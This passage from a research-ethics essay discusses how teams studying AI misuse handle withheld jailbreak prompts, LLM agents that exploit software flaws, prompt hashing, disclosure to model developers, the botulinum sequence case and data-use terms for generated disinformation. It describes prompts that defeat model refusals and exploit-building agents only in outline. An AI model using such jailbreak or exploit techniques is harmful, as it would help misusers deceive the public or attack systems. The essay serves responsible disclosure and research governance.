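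Rohlf also argued that releasing the material would have put nobody at risk, since attackers probably have similar tools and defenders benefit from open discussion. That argument is convincing for the 11 public exploits but less so for the agent, which someone could have used on flaws disclosed the following week. Fang and colleagues had themselves been frustrated by missing details. Another team's agent had performed much worse than theirs, but that team had not released the details, so they could only guess that the prompt was the reason.

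The same four researchers and three colleagues addressed part of the objection in their next paper, *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024), which doesn't cite Rohlf. They chose 14 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. They write that they manually ensured the agents did not search for the flaws. A group of cooperating agents, given no descriptions of the flaws, exploited 42% of them within five attempts. This is a better design, but readers again had to trust the team's account because the researchers released neither code nor prompts. OpenAI had asked them to keep their agents confidential.

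Later tests were easier to check. *CVE-Bench* (2025) contains 40 critical flaws, each with a copy of the vulnerable application and a working exploit for comparison. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), the best early result with descriptions was 12.5%, in March 2025, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached 90% in February 2026. Auditors found problems with how the original version of the benchmark measured success, a check nobody could have made on the 15-flaw study. The 90% result comes from that original version, and the benchmark has since changed.

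There is little doubt now that language models can turn security fixes into working exploits. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave Anthropic's models recent fixes and asked them to work out how to attack software that lacked them. Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of 18 flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine and 8 of 21 in Windows. To count as a success, a Firefox exploit had to read a randomly generated secret from the unfixed version and fail on the fixed one. Because the models had no internet access, readers can tell without seeing the prompts that the models couldn't have copied an attack from a website during the test, although readers still have to trust Anthropic's account of the setup.

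None of this shows that GPT-4 could do the same in April 2024. Rohlf's post is now a poor guide to what models can do, but its criticism of the evidence was fair. The 87% figure may have been right, but there is still no public record that would let anyone check it.

### When the model is closed

Publishing a prompt doesn't guarantee replication either. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that closed models are unsuitable for most research on how models behave. They call a model closed if people can use it only through its maker's service, without access to its weights or inner workings.

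Results can become hard or impossible to check if the maker changes or withdraws the model. On a test of recognising prime numbers, scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Neither of those versions of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can replicate research on them, even with the prompts.

Users also see the behaviour of a whole product, which may include hidden instructions, filters and web search. In a misuse study, a refusal might come from a separate filter rather than the model. If refusals fell after an update, a researcher couldn't tell whether the maker had retrained the model or loosened the filter. Closed services provide little information beyond the text, which makes it hard to measure how close a model came to refusing.

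How much it matters that a model is closed depends on the claim. Michaelov and colleagues accept closed models for an existence proof, which shows only that a system can do something. One article by GPT-4o that tailors a false story to parents is enough to prove that GPT-4o could write one. The claim that it refuses 1% of such requests is a measurement, and it holds reliably only for the version tested. Comparing its refusals with Gemma's is harder still, because GPT-4o comes with components that nobody outside OpenAI can inspect.

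For a study of closed models, then, a published prompt gradually loses its scientific value and the saved outputs become the only lasting evidence, so researchers should keep outputs and logs carefully. This is a weak reason to withhold the personalized disinformation study's prompts, because five of its six models can be downloaded and a stored copy doesn't change. Michaelov and colleagues warn that differences in hardware and software can still affect the results, so the team should record those too.

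### Substitutes for public prompts

A team that withholds its prompts can replace some of what readers lose, most easily with a structured description. This lists the parts of each prompt, their order and length, and what changes between conditions. It should also report how many versions the team tried. For PerDisNews, even the average length of the request at each of the three levels of personalization would be useful. Readers could see how much the lengths differed, and a misuser would learn almost nothing from them. A description can't show whether a particular phrase caused the result, and readers have to trust that it is accurate. A very detailed one may also let a misuser rebuild the prompt.

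Harmless parallel prompts keep the structure of the originals but change the subject. The carrot team could withhold its request for articles about carrot juice and insulin, and publish the same request about carrots that glow in the dark. Outsiders could then run it and check whether the articles suit their readers. They would learn little about refusals, because the harmless request gives no grounds for refusal. The method also fails when the dangerous part is the technique. If a certain way of asking gets past a model's refusals, the harmless version reveals it, and a misuser can apply it to a harmful subject.

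Reviewers can read the real prompts in confidence. The researchers who designed toxic molecules with drug-discovery software let reviewers see the details they left out of their paper. A reviewer could confirm that the requests at each level differ only in what they say about the readers, or notice that one of them also tells the model to ignore its rules. This takes about an hour and catches mistakes that recounting the outputs would miss. But reading a prompt doesn't show that it produced the reported results, most reviewers won't have time to run it, and later readers have to rely on the reviewers' judgment.

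The team can give the prompts to an independent replicator, who agrees to keep them secret, generates new outputs and publishes the results. This is the best substitute for publishing the prompts when the aim is to test a cause, provided the replicator may change the prompts as well as repeat them. For PerDisNews, the replicator could add the bus timetable to test whether length explains the fall in refusals. This wouldn't take very much computing. Generating all the texts took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with about 1,000 for scoring them, and a replicator interested in refusals could start with Gemma alone.

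Government evaluators already do something similar for whole models. The UK's AI Security Institute tested both Mythos and GPT-5.5, and Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that it found them comparable. Outsiders without access have to test something else. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes how researchers at AISLE examined claims about Mythos by giving other models some of the same problems. They asked those models to explain how an attack might work, not to build one, but people cited the study as proof of much more. A replicator with the real prompts avoids this confusion. Readers still depend on that one person's competence and independence, so the team shouldn't choose a close colleague.

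None of these methods stops a team from changing its prompts after seeing the results. Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, warn that researchers can keep adjusting a prompt until it gives the answer they want. Their warning is about using language models to analyse data, but a team studying misuse has the same temptation. If it tries 40 wordings and reports the one with the largest effect, that effect may be mostly luck. Kosch and Feger recommend registering prompts in advance and documenting later changes. A team that wants to keep its prompts secret can register a cryptographic hash of each version instead.

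A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. It is practically impossible to work backwards from the string, or to find another text that produces it. The procedure is simple:

1. Before generating any outputs, the team puts each prompt in a separate file and adds a long random string to it.
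2. It calculates the hash of each file and publishes the hashes somewhere that records the date.
3. It does the same for any prompt it adds or changes later, including those that fail.
4. When it eventually releases a file, anyone can calculate the hash again and compare it with the published one.

The random string protects prompts that are easy to guess. Without it, a reader intent on misuse could hash thousands of likely wordings and check whether any matched. Keeping the prompts in separate files lets the team release its plain requests early and withhold the one that defeats a model's refusals.

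A matching hash proves that the prompt hasn't changed since the team published the hash, but not that this prompt produced the outputs or that the team registered everything it tried. An independent replicator can test whether the prompt gives similar results, but readers have to trust the team about whether it made unregistered attempts.

Readers also can't check the hash until the team releases the file, so the team should announce a date or a condition for release, such as newer models reliably refusing the prompt. It should leave a copy with someone outside the team, because researchers change jobs and lose files, and a lost prompt can't be recovered from its hash.

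## Notifying model developers and timing publication

A team that withholds a prompt from the public can still give it to the developer of the model whose safeguards it bypasses. The developer needs the exact wording to see what went wrong, and can't get it from the paper. Researchers may rarely share such prompts with developers. In Happe and Cito's audit, nine papers involved getting around a model's safeguards, and none of them reported telling the developer.

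Almost every part of coordinated disclosure is more complicated for language models than for conventional software. With conventional software, the person who finds a flaw agrees on a publication date with the program's maintainer, who releases a fix by then. If the flaw affects several companies, a coordinator such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can help them act together.

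### How a model weakness differs from a software bug

A good patch removes a software flaw, but a model's responses vary, so an update may only make a prompt work less often. If a prompt defeats a model's refusals in 80% of attempts before an update and 30% afterward, someone has to decide whether that counts as fixed. A complete fix may not exist. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, analysed the disclosure policies of 264 companies that make AI products. Google explained that it excludes jailbreaks because fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". Seven companies excluded some reports because they considered the reported behaviour normal for a model.

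A prompt that works on one company's model may also work on others. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same weakness. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* proposes that developers tell each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Until they do so routinely, a research team should try its prompt on other leading models before deciding whom to notify. Otherwise, other companies' users may still be exposed when the paper comes out.

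A long delay before publication makes much less sense for a downloadable model than for one that the developer runs on its own computers. Google could train the next version of Gemma to refuse more often, but the copies already on other people's computers would stay the same however long the researchers waited. Telling the developer is still worthwhile, since it may be about to release a successor.

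### Finding someone to tell

Piao and colleagues found that 36% of the companies they studied had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among companies that provide models, only 8% lacked one, so a research team can usually find somewhere to report. But the channel may not cover the problem the team studied. The policies mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three companies accepted them as eligible vulnerabilities.

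A company may want a report even if it won't pay for it. Anthropic's main bug bounty pays people for finding flaws. The company's May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful content from the programme but gives an email address for reporting them. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists a different address for the same purpose, so a careful team might write to both. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March, also excludes jailbreaks, although the company may reward a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a clear remedy (OpenAI, 2026).

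OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks through private programmes. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its reward for a universal jailbreak of its biology safeguards to $50,000. Participants must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The agreement for an earlier round covered all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*. A researcher who accepts such terms may be unable to publish even the fact that the safeguards failed, so a team that plans to write a paper is better off keeping the study out of these programmes.

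Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems from developers, security organisations and AI incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. Researchers who found a weakness in several companies' models had to fill in a separate form for each company.

FLARE-AI is an online form that produces one standard report and can send it to several developers, coordinators and databases. It has only six required questions and doesn't store the report. Following a 2025 paper by Longpre and others, its designers accept reports of every kind of flaw. They define a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. By that definition, a model that writes disinformation on request has a flaw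 if its developer forbids such use, even if the user didn't have to trick it. The designers have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster fixes.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends centres that would route reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to reports tagged with the names of its models. Wide distribution is useful for a description of a weakness but risky for a working prompt, because any recipient could leak it. The team should send the prompt only to developers whose models it affects, and to a coordinator if it needs one. It should send public incident databases only the description.

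### What to send

Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, for instance through the company's website or another company's product. Most of the forms ask only for the model's name. For a misuse study, the report should also contain the exact prompt, the settings, a few outputs and the number of attempts that succeeded. The success rate matters because some companies reject reports of problems they can't reproduce. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, for example, accepts attacks that hijack another user's AI agent only if they work at least half the time.

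In its report, the team should state what it will publish and when. Recipients of such reports called this information critical for deciding which ones to handle first, but only two of the 12 systems include a question about whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to.

A report should never include sexual images of children, because possessing or sending such images, including ones a model generated, may be a crime even for someone reporting a fault. FLARE-AI asks about such material at the start and directs the reporter to the proper authorities.

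### How long to wait

Some of the policies that Piao and colleagues read promise a response within 90 days, and others only "as soon as possible". Anthropic promises to acknowledge a vulnerability report within three business days but sets no deadline for resolving it. For flaws that it finds in other people's software, its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* does give a target of 30 days before sharing details of the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, with earlier release possible once a patch is out.

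A research team could borrow the 45 days. That is probably enough for a company to adjust a filter on its own service, though perhaps not to retrain a model. For the carrot-juice study, whose riskiest prompt defeats the fourth model's refusals, the schedule might look like this:

1. **Day 0.** Send the report, including the prompt and the planned publication date.
2. **Day 7.** If nobody has replied, try another address at the company.
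3. **Day 14.** If there is still no reply, ask a coordinator for help.
4. **Day 30.** Run the prompt again on the current model and send the developer the result.
5. **Day 45.** Publish the paper, with the dates of the messages and the result of the new test.

The team should be prepared for the developer not to reply. Piao and colleagues cite an earlier group that reported a weakness in several commercial language systems but received little response, and most of the providers didn't fix it at the time. If the developer never answers, the team can publish its findings on schedule and still withhold the prompt, because the prompt is just as useful to misusers whether or not the developer replies.

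Delaying publication further is reasonable when the developer explains what it is doing and names a new date. Publishing early may also be justified if people misusing the model have already found the prompt, since the public then gains more from a warning.

### Advance notice and the developer's influence

Notifying the developer first gives it a chance to protect users before the paper draws attention to the weakness. The developer can also search its own records for people already using similar prompts, which no outsider can do. It may correct errors in the study, for instance by explaining that a separate filter produced some of the refusals. Notification adds little delay if the researchers send the report when they submit the paper, because peer review usually takes longer than 45 days.

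The objection to notifying the developer before publication is that it has a commercial interest in the result and may ask for repeated delays or press the team to leave things out. Fang and colleagues, for example, kept their hacking agent's prompt private after a request from OpenAI. A developer could also train its model to refuse the exact prompts it received, so that they fail after publication while slightly different wordings still work. A team can guard against this by holding back a few rewordings and using them to test the fix.

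In its terms, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish and leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies. But it asks them not to reveal even the existence of a vulnerability to anyone else until it gives written permission, and it sets no deadline for giving it. Jailbreaks are outside the programme, so it's unclear whether this request applies to them.

The same uncertainty affects the policy's safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. The rules allow testing only to find and report a vulnerability, and researchers may exploit it only as far as they need to prove it exists. The carrot-juice team needs 100 articles from each model to measure how often the model refuses, far more than they need to prove that a vulnerability exists. A university's lawyers should review this before the study starts.

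These are good reasons to deny a developer a veto over publication, but they don't give the team much reason to keep the developer uninformed. The team can report the weakness and announce its publication date without asking permission, claiming a reward or signing anything. OpenAI takes a somewhat similar approach, generally staying out of other companies' bug bounty programmes when it finds flaws in their products, according to its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*.

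### The botulinum toxin sequence

Researchers who withhold information until it is safe to publish need a way to tell when it has become safe. A team of microbiologists faced this problem with a new form of botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison among the deadliest substances known.

In October 2013, Stephen Arnon and colleagues at the California Department of Public Health reported finding a new botulinum toxin in a sample from a sick baby, and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. They feared that someone could use its genetic sequence to make a weapon, so the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* let them leave the sequence out. *Clarification Regarding Novel Clostridium botulinum Toxin* (Korch, 2014) quotes the journal's editors, who wrote that the team was withholding the sequence "until appropriate countermeasures were developed".

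Casadevall, Enquist and colleagues (2013), in *Redaction of Sensitive Data in the Publication of Dual Use Research*, praised the decision to withhold the sequence and knew of no earlier example in the life sciences. They also asked who would be allowed to see it, how other scientists would confirm the work, and whether the secrecy would ever end.

GBH's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014), an investigation by National Public Radio, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) first asked for the toxin-producing bacterial strain in 2011. Officials asked again at a meeting in May 2012 so that they could test stockpiled treatments, but the CDC did not receive the strain until January 2014. For more than two years, its scientists could not check whether the country's emergency antitoxin worked against the toxin.

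Other researchers lost time too. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years, could not confirm that this one was new. Andreas Rummel, at Hannover Medical School, said that even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories recognise the toxin in patients. The investigation found no patients harmed by the delay.

When the CDC finally tested the strain, the stockpiled antitoxin protected mice. Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) explains that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. A countermeasure had probably existed all along, but the people best placed to discover this did not have the strain. The original alarm still had some basis, since a later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, reports that antitoxins neutralise the toxin at least 20 times less efficiently than they neutralise the standard types. The CDC's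 Susan Maslanka told the news service CIDRAP that the California team might have used a weaker antitoxin.

Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration, rather than the original authors, ended the secrecy by sequencing the strain again with Rummel. Gonzalez-Escalona, Thirunavukkarasu and colleagues (2014), in *Draft Genome Sequence of Bivalent Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060*, put the result in a public database that December. The CDC did not publish its full study until June 2015, but CIDRAP reports that the FDA scientists had consulted the agency and knew its early results. The California team published its own complete genome of the strain in 2021, in Dover, Barash and colleagues' *Closed Genome Sequence of Clostridium botulinum Strain IBCA10-7060 Type Bh*.

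Most of the known harm came from withholding the strain from government laboratories, which the team could have avoided while still leaving the sequence out of the journal. Paul Keim, a former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, thought the redaction was sound but argued that the team could have shared the sequence confidentially, through a third party with no stake in the research or with a "sunset clause" that required its eventual release. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) adds that the secrecy was meant to last until there was a treatment, but reduced the number of groups able to work on one.

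It also seems that nobody outside the team was responsible for ending the hold on the sequence. Korch, writing for the Department of Health and Human Services, says that the government neither recommended withholding the sequence nor set any conditions on publication. The California department later said it had handed decisions about release to the federal government.

One of the journal's reviewers suggested delaying the paper for a year or two and then printing it in full, and the virologist Ron Fouchier made a similar argument to the science journalist Branswell. But the editors thought other scientists needed to know about the toxin quickly. For most misuse studies, the same reasoning favours publishing the finding without delay and deciding about the prompts separately.

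### Deciding when to release the prompts

A false article about carrot juice is much less dangerous than botulinum toxin, but a misuse study can have the same problem. If a team promises to release its prompts once models refuse them, nobody else can test whether models now do. The prompts will stay secret unless the team keeps checking or gives them to someone who will.

| Condition for release | How to check it | What could go wrong |
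|---|---|---|
| The developer has retired the model | Confirm that nobody can use it, then try the prompt on its successor | The prompt may still work on other companies' models |
| The developer has fixed the weakness | Run the prompt and several rewordings on current models | The developer may have blocked only the original wording |
| The method is public anyway | Compare the prompt with published ones on the same models | The published prompts may look similar but work less well |

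For a downloadable model such as Vicuna, the conditions about retirement and repair may never be met, because old copies remain in use. It is more useful to ask whether the prompt still gives misusers anything they couldn't easily get from a published prompt or a more compliant model.

Prompts can become more dangerous over time as well as safer. Lewis and colleagues point out that information can become more hazardous, for example when a technique that depends on it gets cheaper. A prompt that produces clumsy articles today might produce convincing ones with next year's model. A review should therefore include new models as well as the ones in the study, and a fixed release date needs an exception for prompts that have become more dangerous.

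Before publishing, the team should set a date for reviewing what it withholds, preferably in the plan it gives the ethics board. After publication, the grant will run out, and the team may come to like the secrecy because nobody can show that its results were wrong. Putting the date in the paper lets other researchers hold the team to it.

It helps to make release the default. The carrot-juice team could promise to test its withheld prompt every six months and publish it after 18 months, unless the prompt still made a widely used model much more likely to give dangerous medical advice than a plain request did. The person named in the team's ethics submission would decide, and the team would publish the reason for any extension and set a new date.

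## Writing the dataset terms: research only, non-commercial, no re-sharing

A team that keeps its prompts secret may still want other researchers to have the outputs. The carrot-juice team plans to share its edited articles on request. To do so, it needs a data-use agreement, a contract in which recipients accept conditions on how they use a dataset. Zugecova and colleagues limited PerDisNews to non-commercial research and reserved the right to forbid re-sharing. A full agreement also has to cover how recipients store the texts, when they delete them and what happens if they break the rules.

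### Nine clauses

The wording below is a starting point for a university's lawyers. "You" means the recipient's institution. The institution should sign because it can discipline its staff and will still be there after a doctoral student leaves.

| Clause | Model wording | What it prevents | Whom it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | You may use the texts only to study, detect or reduce the misuse of language models, in the project you described to us. | Training a model to write better false articles | Researchers with other interests, such as linguists |
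| Non-commercial use | You may not sell the texts or use them to develop or run a commercial product. | Companies profiting from the texts | Detector companies and probably social media platforms |
| No re-sharing | You may not give the texts to anyone outside the project, or upload them to a service that may keep them. | Copies that the team can't trace | Anyone who wants to build a public benchmark from them |
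| Secure storage | You must encrypt the texts and let only project members open them. | Leaks through shared folders and lost laptops | Almost nobody |
| No prompt recovery | You may not try to work out our prompts from the texts without our written consent. | A recipient recovering a withheld prompt | Researchers who study prompt recovery |
| Deletion | You must delete all copies when the project ends and confirm this in writing. | Forgotten copies | Institutions that have to keep research data for years |
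| Published results | You may publish findings and extracts of up to 50 words without our approval. You must ask us before releasing a model trained on the texts. | The team blocking criticism; a trained model spreading what the texts contain | Researchers who release all their models openly |
| Affected people | If someone complains about a text that concerns them, you must stop using it and tell us within five working days. | Further use of a text that harms a real person | Nobody |
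| Breach | If you break these terms, we may end your access and inform your funder. We will not penalise an accident that you report within two working days. | Recipients hiding a leak | Institutions that won't accept the penalties |

"Research only" is too vague on its own, because it would also permit research into making propaganda more persuasive. The purpose clause should name the uses the team wants to allow. A recipient who later thinks of a second project can ask again.

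The ban on prompt recovery should cover only attempts to reconstruct the original prompts from the texts, because recipients must remain free to write new prompts from the description in the paper.

A strict ban on re-sharing can also hinder ordinary research. Many researchers now use a chatbot to score texts, which means sending the texts to the chatbot's maker. Testing a commercial detector also means sending texts to the company behind it. Heppell and colleagues observe that products such as ZeroGPT claim high accuracy without publicising their methods, so independent tests of them are useful. The model wording allows these uses if the company promises not to keep the texts.

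Once recipients delete the dataset, their findings are harder to check. The team can reduce this problem by numbering each version of the dataset, keeping a copy of every version, and letting recipients keep their scores along with each text's ID number. A critic could then ask the team for the same version and repeat the analysis.

People named in the articles will rarely see a restricted dataset, so mostly researchers will see a contact address inside it. If the address were also in the paper, a doctor who heard about the study could ask whether they are quoted in any of the articles.

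### Does "non-commercial" exclude defenders?

Companies run the social media platforms where false articles spread, and they also sell many of the detectors. A platform that tested its filters on the carrot-juice articles would be improving its business, and a detector company would be improving its product. The model wording clearly bars the detector company from using the texts. The platform might argue that its safety team doesn't make money, but a cautious lawyer would probably tell it not to apply. Nobody seems to have counted how many defenders such clauses exclude.

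The non-commercial clause is much less effective against the people the team is worried about. One of the main fears behind the PerDisNews terms was a disinformation campaign sponsored by a foreign government, whose propaganda office isn't a commercial user. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, found the same gap in the licence of DukeMTMC, a dataset for tracking people across several cameras. The licence banned commercial use, but government use can raise similar or greater ethical concerns. A non-commercial clause rules out someone who publishes false health stories for advertising money, but that person is unlikely to ask a university for permission.

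There are still reasons to keep some restriction. A team may not want a company to profit from publicly funded work and give nothing back. It may also worry that a company will put the texts into a large training collection, where nobody can control what they are used with. A narrower clause could deal with both concerns:

"You may not sell the texts. A company may use them to test or improve detection, content moderation or a model's refusals, if it publishes a summary of its results."

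This wording lets the platform and the detector company use the dataset without opening it to every business. A company that wants to keep its results secret would not get the texts, which seems an acceptable tradeoff.

### Copyright in machine-written text

A copyright licence lets people do something the owner could otherwise forbid, so text that nobody owns can't be licensed. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that nobody owns most AI output. The companies that make the models generally don't claim to own that output, and under American law they probably can't.

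The US Copyright Office took a similar view in its January 2025 report on AI output. It concluded that copyright protects such a work only where a person determined its creative content, and that writing a prompt is normally not enough. In March 2025, a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that American copyright requires a human author. The applicant had named a machine as the only author of a picture, so the court did not have to decide how much human contribution would be enough.

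Copyright may still protect the parts of a dataset that people write, such as the documentation and the comments that explain their ratings. It can also protect a creative selection or arrangement of texts, though not the texts themselves. PerDisNews has a fairly weak claim to that protection, because the team chose the stories and groups but didn't pick out the articles it liked. The carrot-juice team's editing is unlikely to help much either, since it only removed names and workplaces.

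European law offers another possible basis. A 1996 directive gives the maker of a database a separate 15-year right to stop others from taking a substantial part of it, provided the maker invested substantially in obtaining, checking or presenting the contents. In 2004, in a dispute over British horse-racing data, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that spending on creating the data does not count towards that investment.

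That ruling would probably exclude the computing time that Zugecova's team spent generating its articles. The time spent scoring them might count as checking, or a court might decide that it only created more data. The right belongs to makers based in the EU, so the Kempelen Institute, which is in Slovakia, could at least argue that scoring counts as checking, while an American university normally couldn't.

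### Why a Creative Commons licence won't work

Researchers often share data under a licence from Creative Commons, a nonprofit that publishes free standard licences. None of these licences can ban re-sharing, because they all let recipients pass on copies. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts licences by what they allow, and even the strictest Creative Commons type, which forbids commercial use and altered versions, permits non-commercial sharing.

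CC BY-NC allows non-commercial sharing, so a team that writes "CC BY-NC, do not redistribute" contradicts itself. It can't easily correct the mistake later, because the licence is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms. The licence also has no effect where the team has no rights to license, which may be the case for machine-written text. The team should write its own agreement and choose "other" if a repository asks for a licence.

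### What a contract can and can't do

A data-use agreement doesn't depend on copyright. The recipient promises not to re-share the texts in return for access, and that promise holds no matter who owns them. But a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If a recipient leaves the carrot-juice articles in a public folder and a stranger copies them to a website, the recipient has broken the agreement but the stranger hasn't. Henderson and Lemley make the same point about AI companies' terms, which they say do not "run with" a model's output.

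Even a signed promise may be hard to enforce in the United States, where some courts refuse to uphold a contract term that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. Henderson and Lemley focus mainly on terms that companies impose on large numbers of users, but they also point out that the law treats access to information differently from copying it. A signed agreement for unpublished texts is therefore probably stronger than a notice beside a public download. The team would still be unlikely to win much money, because it gave the texts away and would struggle to prove a financial loss.

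AI companies had not set an encouraging example in enforcing their own terms. By late 2024, according to Henderson and Lemley, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach, although some had suspended accounts. People had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make sexual pictures of others without their consent, which its licence almost certainly forbids, but no private lawsuit followed. San Francisco's city attorney did sue the owners of websites that misused such models. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislation, rather than private terms, separate good uses of AI from bad ones.

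### What the models' developers allow

The research team has also accepted terms from the developers whose models it tested. Henderson and Lemley found that several companies disclaim ownership of the output, or assign their rights to the user, but forbid the user to build a competing product with it. Such terms don't generally stop a team from publishing what a model wrote, but they matter more to a recipient who wants to train a model on the texts.

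Bans on harmful use are a separate issue. Heppell and colleagues write that using their prompts for anything except research would violate OpenAI's usage policy. A team that relies on a research exception should check that it also covers sharing the outputs.

Terms for downloadable models vary. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) quotes Google's terms for Gemma, which require anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 also covers outputs, and anyone who distributes a model trained on them must begin that model's name with "Llama". PerDisNews contains articles generated with both models. A detector company that received only the articles, and never accepted Meta's licence, might not have to follow the naming rule but would want to know about it.

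Developers change their terms, so the team should save a copy of each developer's terms on the day it generates the texts. It should also label every text with the model that produced it, so that a recipient who can't accept one developer's terms can leave out the texts from that developer's models.

### Whether people keep to the terms

Peng and colleagues studied what happened to a dataset whose licence did ban re-sharing. They examined 946 papers that cited three image collections for recognising faces or people, or datasets and models derived from those collections. The creators of two of the collections, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, withdrew them in April 2019 after an investigation raised ethical concerns about how they had collected the images and how others were using them.

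MS-Celeb-1M's licence permitted only non-commercial research and banned sharing the dataset or anything derived from it. After its withdrawal, anyone could still get the original from Academic Torrents or Archive.org, and five derived datasets still contained its images. Researchers kept using both MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, mostly through derivatives. In a sample of a fifth of the papers, Peng and colleagues counted 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC in work published in 2020.

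The creators were partly responsible, because they hadn't clearly told people to stop. Microsoft, which created MS-Celeb-1M, said only that "the research challenge is over". The dataset's licence disappeared along with the official website, so later users might never have seen the ban.

The non-commercial term was no more effective. Peng and colleagues found 21 software repositories offering models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, of which only three kept the restriction and 18 used licences that allow commercial use. It was unclear whether the original licence applied to trained models, and many developers assumed that such licences didn't. One wrote in an online forum that people assume this "because it would be extremely inconvenient if they did". Peng and colleagues call their evidence on commercial use tentative, but it is a good reason to mention trained models in the agreement.

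Recent audits have measured the loss of licence terms on a much larger scale. The 2025 audit by Jewitt, Li and colleagues covered 364,917 datasets and about 1.6 million models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them. It also covered 136,375 GitHub repositories that used the more popular models. The researchers compared the licences at each step, from dataset to model and from model to software.

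| Step | Non-commercial terms kept | Licence conflicts, by the audit's rules | Licence conflicts, by an EU tool's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 20.7% | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| Model to software | 6.7% | 35.5% | 3.2% |

The audit's headline figure of 35.5% depends heavily on how the researchers decide that two licences conflict. Most of the difference comes from special licences for AI models, which the EU tool wasn't designed to assess. The figures for the first step are more consistent, and that step is closer to what might happen to a collection of articles.

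The audit's low rates for keeping non-commercial terms are better evidence that the next user won't see the restriction than that four in five developers broke a licence. The audit relied on labels, which developers sometimes get wrong, and a programmer can put a permissive licence on their own code while still obeying the terms of the model it uses. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, which covers two million models on Hugging Face, also found that licences became looser as developers adapted one another's models, sometimes in ways the original terms may have forbidden.

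Developers also neglect much easier obligations. Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache let people do almost anything with a work if they keep the licence text and the copyright notice. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked for both in supply chains where the dataset, model and application all had permissive labels. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. When a dataset had both the text and the notice, 27.59% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Only 5.75% of applications kept the notice from a model they used.

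These studies concern public licences, which people can ignore without having read them. UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on half a million British volunteers, is a closer comparison for a data-use agreement. It reviews researchers' applications and requires their institutions to sign a contract.

In April 2026, UK Biobank found its data for sale on a Chinese shopping site. Its chief executive, Rory Collins, told volunteers in *A message to our participants* that the data had come from three academic institutions that had signed contracts. Alibaba, which owns the site, removed the listings, and UK Biobank learned that nobody had bought the data. UK Biobank suspended the institutions and the individuals involved.

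Carelessness had already caused many other leaks. Rocher and Morley, in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, describe researchers repeatedly uploading participants' data to GitHub by accident, which led UK Biobank to send at least 80 legal takedown notices. One file contained hospital diagnoses and appointment dates for more than 400,000 people. Over 22,000 researchers have used the data, so most have probably kept their promise, but a small minority exposed most of the volunteers.

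Anyone sharing machine-written text may be unable to rely on copyright notices as UK Biobank did. A post in Hacker News' *UK Biobank health data keeps ending up on GitHub* explains that UK Biobank used the notices as a last resort, against GitHub users it couldn't identify and had probably never given access. It turned to copyright because it had no contract with those people. The carrot-juice team may have neither a contract with whoever reposts its articles nor copyright in the text. It could ask a website to remove the articles, but the website might not have to comply.

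UK Biobank now relies less on researchers' promises. It limits the size of the files they can take off its platform and checks exported files every day. Its *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to run a checking tool before they post code, and threatens permanent bans and legal proceedings. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that access will reopen in phases, with stricter vetting and more active monitoring. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes more generally that approving people beforehand is not enough and oversight has to continue once they have the data.

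### What a ban on re-sharing can achieve

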